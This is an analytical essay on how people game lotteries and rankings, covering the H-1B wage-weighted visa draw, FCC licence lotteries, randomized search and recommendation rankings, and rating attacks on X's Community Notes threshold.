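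Offering a higher salary is exploitation if the raise exists only on the form, but not if the employer pays it, because DHS wants employers to offer higher wages. Employers can't change the wage levels, which come from a national survey, but they may be able to have a job compared with different levels by putting it under another occupational code or claiming another workplace. DHS discusses manipulation of wages, codes and locations under separate headings in the rule. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *USCIS Completes H-1B Lottery* expects USCIS to check more closely whether a wage level fits the job, because the new petition form asks about the job's requirements.

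The first results don't show how much of this happened. Geo News (2026) reported that registrations fell by 38.5 percent to 211,600 and only 17.7 percent of approved candidates were at the lowest wage level (level I). USCIS cited the figures as evidence that the days of mass, low-wage registration were over. But each level I worker had a quarter as many tickets as a level IV worker, so level I's share of approved candidates would have been smaller than its share of registrations even if no employer had changed a salary.

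The fall in registrations could reflect a new fee as much as the weighted draw. In September 2025 the government imposed a $100,000 fee on employers bringing new H-1B workers from overseas, which litigation later blocked temporarily, according to IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026). To measure manipulation at the lines between wage levels, a researcher would need the distribution of offered salaries around each line before and after the weighted draw began, and a check on what employers later paid.

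### Licences and contracts by draw

In 1984 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules for awarding mobile phone licences by lottery, to avoid long hearings on competing applications. The D.C. Circuit (1987), a federal appeals court, upheld the decision because of the number of applications waiting, and by 1991 the FCC had held draws for every rural market. Entering was cheap, so the lottery attracted many more applications. The total is usually put at nearly 400,000. Firms sold ready-made applications to people who had no plans to run a phone company.

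Suppose a winner can resell a licence for $1 million, and an application costs $200, the filing fee that RCR Wireless mentions for some of these licences. With N applications in the draw, one more is worth about $1 million divided by N, so new applications are profitable until there are 5,000. By then, applicants have spent a total of $1 million on a licence worth $1 million. A $10,000 fee would limit the number of applications to 100. Applicants would still spend the same total, but the public would receive it, and officials would have far fewer forms to process.

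The FCC screened lottery applicants mostly after the draw. For areas that the first licensees had left without service, it reviewed the winner's application, then let others object, and held another draw if it refused the licence. Some winners in rural markets also turned out not to qualify. RCR Wireless describes three whose foreign ownership broke the rules and who got their licences years later, after Congress intervened. Unqualified applicants took up little of the FCC's time unless they won, in which case they could tie up a market for years.

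Resale eventually moved licences to companies that wanted to use them. In its 1994 order on auctions, the FCC pointed out that such sales often involve substantial extra costs and argued that bidding would give licences directly to the firms able to use them best. Competing applications for mobile phone licences went to auction if they were filed on or after July 26, 1993, while earlier ones stayed in the lottery.

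Ecuador awards small construction contracts by lottery among eligible firms, at a price the government sets. Because the price is fixed, a firm can't win with an unrealistically low bid or by shifting the average bid. The remaining ways to cheat are to qualify falsely or to enter through several firms. The economists Paul Carrillo, Dave Donaldson, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal used the lotteries as a source of random variation in demand to study how efficiently production is spread across firms. They did not set out to measure how many firms shared an owner or existed only to enter the draws.

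### When a draw holds up

A lottery is easiest to protect from duplicate entries when the organizer can tell entrants apart. USCIS can do this with people by using their passports. Companies are harder to count because one owner can set up several. Ideas are harder still because they have no unique identifier, and two colleagues may honestly want to pursue similar ones. The Freiraum programme limits how often a group can submit the same summary. An organizer can also reduce the benefit of duplicates by entering each group once, as the US rule does with workers, but rivals in the same department might then have to share an entry.

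Entrants also need a qualification that is hard or risky to fake. Checking everyone before the draw keeps unqualified entrants from reducing the chances of qualified ones, but it takes the most work. For Freiraum it would have meant reviewing thousands of full proposals instead of 461. Checking only the winners takes less work, and it can still deter false entries if a winner who fails the check loses more than the fee. The FCC's applicants risked little more than $200. H-1B employers certify under penalty of perjury that the job offer is real and that they have not colluded to improve the worker's chances.

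A high fee on winners would also discourage placeholder entries. In August 2026, DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit, due at filing, after the draw. Its stated purpose is to raise revenue. An employer with no real job to fill would be unlikely to pay that much, but the fee would also deter many employers with real jobs, so it would select for ability to pay.

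Applicants must not be able to influence the cut-off, as bidders can in an Italian average-bid auction. A wage level from a national survey meets this condition, as does a number of places announced in advance. The draw must also be protected from influence. In Leeds, organizers checked the winners' gender, race, disability and career stage afterwards, and would have drawn again if the result had favoured a privileged group. They didn't need to, but anyone who may repeat a draw after seeing the result has some control over who wins. The organizers could have kept the safeguard and removed most of the discretion by writing down beforehand exactly which results would trigger a second draw.

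## Does randomizing rankings discourage manipulation in search and recommendation?

Randomizing a ranking can discourage small manipulations when the top items are nearly tied. In other conditions it can encourage manipulation, and it gives publishers a reason to submit duplicates. These conclusions come mostly from theory. No published field experiment seems to compare how much people manipulate a strict ranking with how much they manipulate a partly random one. Live tests have mostly measured whether good new items get noticed.

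### Why a ranking is a contest

Search engines traditionally sort pages by their estimated probability of being relevant, a rule called the probability ranking principle. This is a maximizing rule applied to a whole list, so a tiny difference in score can decide which page comes first. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) uses logs from the AltaVista search engine, in which visits to a result at rank k were roughly proportional to $k^{-3/2}$. By that formula, the first result gets 2.8 times as many visits as the second and 32 times as many as the tenth.

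Producers change their content to win exposure. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) mentions musicians who changed the length and structure of songs to suit Spotify's algorithm and payments. In the paper's model, producers who all make the same kind of content make no profit, because they spend everything they gain from exposure on competing for it. That spending improves the content for users, but if the score is faulty, the money can go into exploiting the score instead.

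Edits made to improve a page's ranking can harm searchers even when they add no spam. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, describe a page that contains some information found nowhere else. Its publisher cares more about popular queries, so they delete the unique sections to make the page match those queries better. The remaining text may all be accurate, but people looking for the deleted information can no longer find it. Vasilisky, Kurland and colleagues (2023), in *Content-Based Relevance Estimation in Retrieval Settings with Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations*, also note that such edits can make search less effective even when the edited documents are good. They propose a relevance estimate that accounts for publishers' incentives, which corrects the proxy without changing the selection rule.

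### A coin toss between near-equal pages

Suppose two recipe pages score 70 and 71. First place brings 1,000 visits and second place 354, as the AltaVista formula implies. Under strict ranking, the publisher of the weaker page can raise its score by two points with empty keywords and gain 646 visits. If the search engine instead tosses a coin whenever two scores are within five points, each page gets 677 visits on average, and raising the score by two points gains nothing. To be sure of first place, the weaker page would need a score above 76, and would then gain only 323 visits.

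The coin toss also creates two new thresholds that a page can benefit from crossing. If the rival scores 75.5, a page at 70 can enter the toss by adding half a point, which is worth 323 visits. Under strict ranking, that half point would bring no extra visits.

If a publisher knows only that its page is between 20 points behind and 20 points ahead, with every gap equally likely, one extra point has a 1 in 40 chance of crossing the threshold under strict ranking. Under the coin-toss rule, it has a 2 in 40 chance of crossing one of two thresholds, each worth half as many visits. The expected gain is about 16 visits under either rule. The coin toss therefore reduces the incentive only where publishers expect a near tie more often than a gap of about five points.

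A gradual rule avoids sudden jumps by raising a page's chance of first place evenly, from 0 to 100 percent, as its score goes from 6.5 points behind its rival's to 6.5 points ahead. Each extra point then brings at most about 50 visits, so no publisher will add one if it costs more than those visits are worth. However, a page that really is two points better comes first only 65 percent of the time.

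Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, prove a more general result for accept-or-reject decisions based on one score. They define efficiency as accuracy minus the effort that qualified people waste on raising their scores. Under some natural conditions on costs, one of the most efficient rules is a random one in which the chance of acceptance never rises faster than the cost of a higher score, so nobody has a reason to manipulate.

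In one example, half the applicants are qualified and the others can imitate them. Acceptance raises an applicant's utility by 1, and imitation lowers it by 0.5. Any fixed rule classifies only half the applicants correctly, since everyone who needs to imitate does so. If the rule instead always accepts people who look qualified and accepts the rest half the time, the gain from imitating exactly equals the loss. Nobody imitates, and accuracy rises to 75 percent.

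Often, though, the owner can raise the acceptance threshold instead of randomizing. In another of their examples, scores run from 1 to 100, the true standard is 50, and adding a point uses up a third of the benefit of acceptance. A threshold of 52 sorts everyone correctly, although applicants who truly score 50 or 51 have to raise their scores to reach it.

Once a random rule has stopped manipulation, the owner can trust the scores and would do better by going back to a strict cut-off. Braverman and Garg prove that any random rule more accurate than the best fixed one gives the owner this incentive. A search engine would therefore have to commit to its random order, and publishers would have to believe that commitment. Braverman and Garg suggest that it may be easier to give the decision-maker noisier information, since it can't later use details it never received.

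### Less effort, but weaker picks

In *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021), applicants compete for a fixed number of places, as pages do for the top of a list. One family of rules sets a cut-off at a certain rank and selects at random from the applicants above it. Liu and colleagues show that effort changes the scores but not who has the better chance, because more skilled applicants can reach any given score with less effort.

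The table's figures come from applying their formulas to one of their set-ups, which has places for a fifth of the applicants. Skill is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and an applicant's score is their skill multiplied by the square root of their effort. Their payoff is 1 if they get a place and 0 if they don't, minus the square of their effort.

| Rule | Share of the places' value spent on effort | Average score of those chosen | Average skill of those chosen |
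|---|---|---|---|
| Take the top 20% | 65% | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Draw half of the top 40% | 39% | 1.01 | 1.60 |
| Draw from everyone | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |

Liu and colleagues assume that the school wants high scores because effort means something like studying. Under that assumption, the draw hurts the school a lot. If the effort is useless manipulation, the drop in scores doesn't matter, but the applicants chosen are still 11 percent less skilled on average, because the strict ranking already selected the best ones. In this model, the draw saves applicants work but doesn't correct any selection mistakes, because manipulation wasn't causing any.

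Whether randomizing rankings discourages manipulation depends on whether everyone can raise their score equally easily. When one group gains more points for the same effort, its members can overtake more skilled rivals. Choosing at random from everyone gives the disadvantaged group its best overall chance of a place, and for a large class of skill distributions, each step toward randomness improves that chance.

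More randomness doesn't always reduce effort. If a few applicants are far more skilled than the rest, the school can set two cut-offs and give applicants above the higher one a better chance of a place. Liu and colleagues show that the top applicants may then compete so hard for that better chance that the school gets higher scores than under strict admission.

### When noise makes manipulation worse

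Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, model two producers competing for one user, where one producer's item is better. The platform adds up predictions of clicks, likes and other behaviour, and the predictions contain random errors. Each producer can pay to inflate its score. With a single kind of behaviour, the amount of inflation in equilibrium is

$$e^*=\frac{f(v)}{a},$$

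where v is the honest gap between the two scores, f is the probability density of the difference in noise, and a measures how expensive manipulation is. The noise comes from limited data, but a random number that the platform added to each score on purpose would have the same effect on incentives.

With an honest gap of 1, first place worth 1 and a = 4, the formula gives these results.

| Spread of the noise (standard deviation of the difference) | Inflation by each producer | Chance that the better item comes first |
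|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0001 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.027 | 97.7% |
| 1 | 0.060 | 84.1% |
| 2 | 0.044 | 69.1% |
| 4 | 0.024 | 59.9% |

When there is little noise in the ranking, a small boost to a score can't change the order, so neither producer inflates theirs. Moderate noise gives the weaker item a chance at first place, and both producers start inflating their scores. With a lot of noise, scores hardly affect the order, and both producers stop. Inflation peaks when the spread of the noise equals the gap between the two items' uninflated scores. A platform that adds a little randomness to a ranking with clear winners could therefore get more manipulation as well as worse results.

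Both producers inflate by the same amount, so the user sees the better item as often as if neither had inflated. The user's only loss comes from the noise.

Milli and colleagues present this as the only equilibrium at any cost of manipulation, but that claim is too general. If manipulation cost a quarter as much in the first row of the table, the formula would still predict almost none, yet the weaker producer could inflate its score by 1.2 at a cost of 0.72 and come first 79 percent of the time. In this model, strict rankings lead to little manipulation only when the cost of overtaking a competitor is high.

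### Rankings that change what people write

Ben Basat and colleagues study a different incentive, publishers' choice of topic. They compare the best possible result for users with the worst stable outcome, where "stable" means that no publisher gains by changing its page. They assume that only the top result counts and that the search engine can identify which pages are relevant.

Suppose two-thirds of queries are about pasta and one-third about bread, and two publishers write one page each. If both write about pasta, each answers a third of all queries. Neither would gain by switching to bread, so the bread queries can go unanswered. Ben Basat and colleagues prove that no ranking rule can reliably prevent this when each page covers one topic and the publishers write equally well.

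Randomizing rankings helps when one page can cover both bread and pasta. Suppose a mixed page is worth 0.9 to a reader and a dedicated page is worth 1. Strict ranking puts the dedicated pasta page first for pasta queries, so a publisher who switches to a mixed page keeps only the bread queries and is worse off. If the search engine instead chooses between mixed and dedicated pages at random, with equal odds, on pasta queries, a mixed page earns more than a dedicated bread page whatever the other publisher does, so neither publisher writes only about bread. Once bread-only pages are ruled out, a mixed page also earns more than a dedicated pasta page, so both publishers write mixed pages and the average value to users rises from 0.67 to 0.9.

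Choosing at random between pages of nearly equal quality can also stop a strong publisher from crowding out a weaker one. Suppose publisher A can write either a pasta page of quality 1 or a bread page of quality 0.99, while publisher B can write only a pasta page of quality 0.99. Under strict ranking, A writes about pasta and always beats B, and nobody covers bread. Under random selection, A would win only half the pasta queries, so it would write about bread instead, and users would get both pages.

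When publishers differ in skill, strict ranking can leave users with as little as half the possible benefit. For two publishers, Ben Basat and colleagues prove that a rule that uses a coin toss guarantees users at least 59 percent of that benefit. They also prove that no rule that evaluates each page on its own topic can guarantee more than 75 percent, or more than two-thirds even if the publishers' skills always differ.

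These guarantees assume that a publisher earns more when it serves readers better. That assumption fails for a publisher who makes money from visits to a padded page, and Ben Basat and colleagues leave such cases to later work. The theorems therefore support random order as a way to get more varied content, but they provide little evidence about deliberate exploitation of a faulty score.

Other results show less need to randomize rankings. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies a platform that shows each user the K most relevant items. If K is more than one, users' choices are somewhat unpredictable, and the platform pays creators for satisfaction and not just for views, then the loss from competition between creators is small and shrinks slowly as K grows, in proportion to 1/log K. The platform still picks the highest-scoring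 items, so the randomness comes from the users.

Yao and colleagues also cite a drawback of the Shapley mediator, a recommender designed by Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz that shows items with probabilities based on a formula for sharing credit fairly. The mediator gives creators a stable outcome, but users' total benefit can be arbitrarily far below the best possible.

Papers in this literature often aim for stability because strict rankings can keep publishers rewriting their pages forever. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different ranking principle for this reason. *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz, 2025) keeps the strict ranking and adds a minimum score for each query. This is the satisficing step of threshold-then-randomize, without the random draw.

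To see how a minimum can help, suppose two publishers compete for four queries, and each divides one page among them. Publisher A gives half its page to each of queries 1 and 2, and publisher B does the same for 3 and 4. Without a minimum, A can cut its first two topics to 24 percent each and put 52 percent into query 3. It then beats B on query 3 and still wins queries 1 and 2, because B wrote nothing on them. B will respond, and the rewriting never ends. If a page needs at least 26 percent on a topic to win, A can't win query 3 without losing query 1 or 2. Both publishers therefore keep their original pages, and each query gets half a page.

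The search engine can announce the minimum score or enforce it with dummy pages that have exactly that score. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz prove that it never needs more dummy pages than there are publishers. The minimum doesn't depend on the pages submitted, unlike the cut-off in an Italian average-bid auction, which depends on the bids.

### What live tests, contests and simulations measured

A field experiment on manipulation would have to expose publishers to two ranking rules and observe how they change their content. Ordinary platform tests divide users into two groups, but a publisher usually serves the same page to both. Milli and colleagues add that tests on producers can interfere with tests on users, and that producers in one group affect those in the other.

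The large live tests of exploration, which means showing items whose appeal the system doesn't yet know, measured discovery rather than manipulation. Yi Su and colleagues at Google reported experiments in 2023 on a large short-video platform that set aside some recommendations for new and little-seen videos. They gave separate groups of users separate slices of the video collection, so that a video discovered in one group couldn't benefit the other. They measured how many videos found an audience and how users responded over time. Separating creators in a similar way might make it possible to test for manipulation.

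Pandey and colleagues ran a much smaller live test in 2005 on a website of jokes and quotations, with 962 volunteers over 45 days. One group saw a list sorted by popularity. For the other group, new jokes entered the list just below rank 20. The share of votes that called a joke funny was about 60 percent higher in the second group. The test put new jokes at a fixed position, although people often cite the paper for random ranking. Joke writers also had nothing to gain from cheating in this test.

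The randomized ranking has been studied only in analysis and simulation. It can either keep the top result fixed or randomize from the first place down. About a tenth of the places open to randomization go to pages that no monitored user has visited, in random order. In a simulated community of 10,000 pages and 1,000 users, this raised the average quality of the pages people clicked on, because users found good new pages sooner. Randomizing wasn't needed when pages already had plenty of visitors. The true objective in the simulation was a fixed quality for each page, and page owners couldn't change their pages' popularity, so the simulation didn't test manipulation by owners.

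*Information retrieval meets game theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) examined laboratory contests in which students repeatedly rewrote documents to rank first for a query. The students tended to imitate earlier winners, which is good evidence that authors learn from a ranking. The contests always ranked documents by score, so they didn't test whether a random order would have reduced the copying.

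The closest thing to a direct test is a 2016 simulation by Ben Basat and Kravi, in which publishers stuffed their documents with query terms. Ben Basat and colleagues report that it demonstrated the merits of random ranking. But simulated publishers follow a programmed strategy, and real ones may find a more effective response to random ranking. An inexpensive next step would be a laboratory contest that compares two ranking rules using the same writers and queries.

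### Copies in the draw

An obvious way for publishers to exploit randomized rankings is to submit more pages. Suppose five publishers each have one page, the pages are nearly equal in quality, and each has a 20 percent chance of first place. If one publisher adds four copies of its page, it owns five of the nine entries and its chance rises to 56 percent. Under strict ranking, copies of a page that isn't the best would never come first, although they could fill some of the lower places.

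The scheme of Pandey and colleagues is especially exposed to manipulation because it promotes the pages that nobody has seen. If there are 100 legitimate new pages on a topic and one publisher adds 900, nine out of ten promoted places will go to that publisher. A page leaves the pool once a monitored user has visited it, so the publisher must keep making new ones, which a script can do easily.

*Fair ranking* (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022) raises the same problem for systems that share exposure more evenly among providers. If a provider can make several copies of its profile or products, a rule meant to reduce inequality may increase it.

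The platform can count each publisher once, as the American visa lottery now counts each worker. If it draws a publisher first and then one of that publisher's pages, the chance in the example returns to 20 percent, unless the publisher opens fake accounts.

### The display threshold in Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking feature of the social network X, uses a pass mark for content. Users write notes on misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. A simple average would let the larger political camp decide, so the published algorithm estimates each rating as

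$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n.$$

Here μ is the overall average, $i_u$ reflects how generous user u is, and $f_u f_n$ is the part of the rating that shared viewpoints explain. The remainder, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness score. In the basic version, X shows a note to everyone once this score reaches 0.40. A note that only one side likes usually falls short of that threshold, because the viewpoint term accounts for its good ratings.

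Although the score makes it harder for one camp to promote a bad note, the threshold makes it easier to block a good one. A group that wants to hide a note with a score of 0.42 only has to lower it by slightly more than 0.02. Bao Tran Truong and colleagues simulated such attacks in 2025 and found that 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. Even without an attack, the algorithm held back many helpful notes. Because the raters were simulated, the study shows that the attack can work, but not how often anyone has carried it out.

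X could soften the threshold by showing a note to a share of users that rises from zero at a score of 0.35 to 100 percent at 0.45. Pushing a note from 0.42 down to 0.39 would then cut its audience from 70 to 40 percent of users, whereas today the note would disappear. But a note at 0.38, which nobody sees today, would reach 30 percent of users, so a group that likes a weak note would gain by pushing it up from 0.35. Whether this would be an improvement depends on the scores at which most attacks take place, and X's public rating data might help researchers find out.
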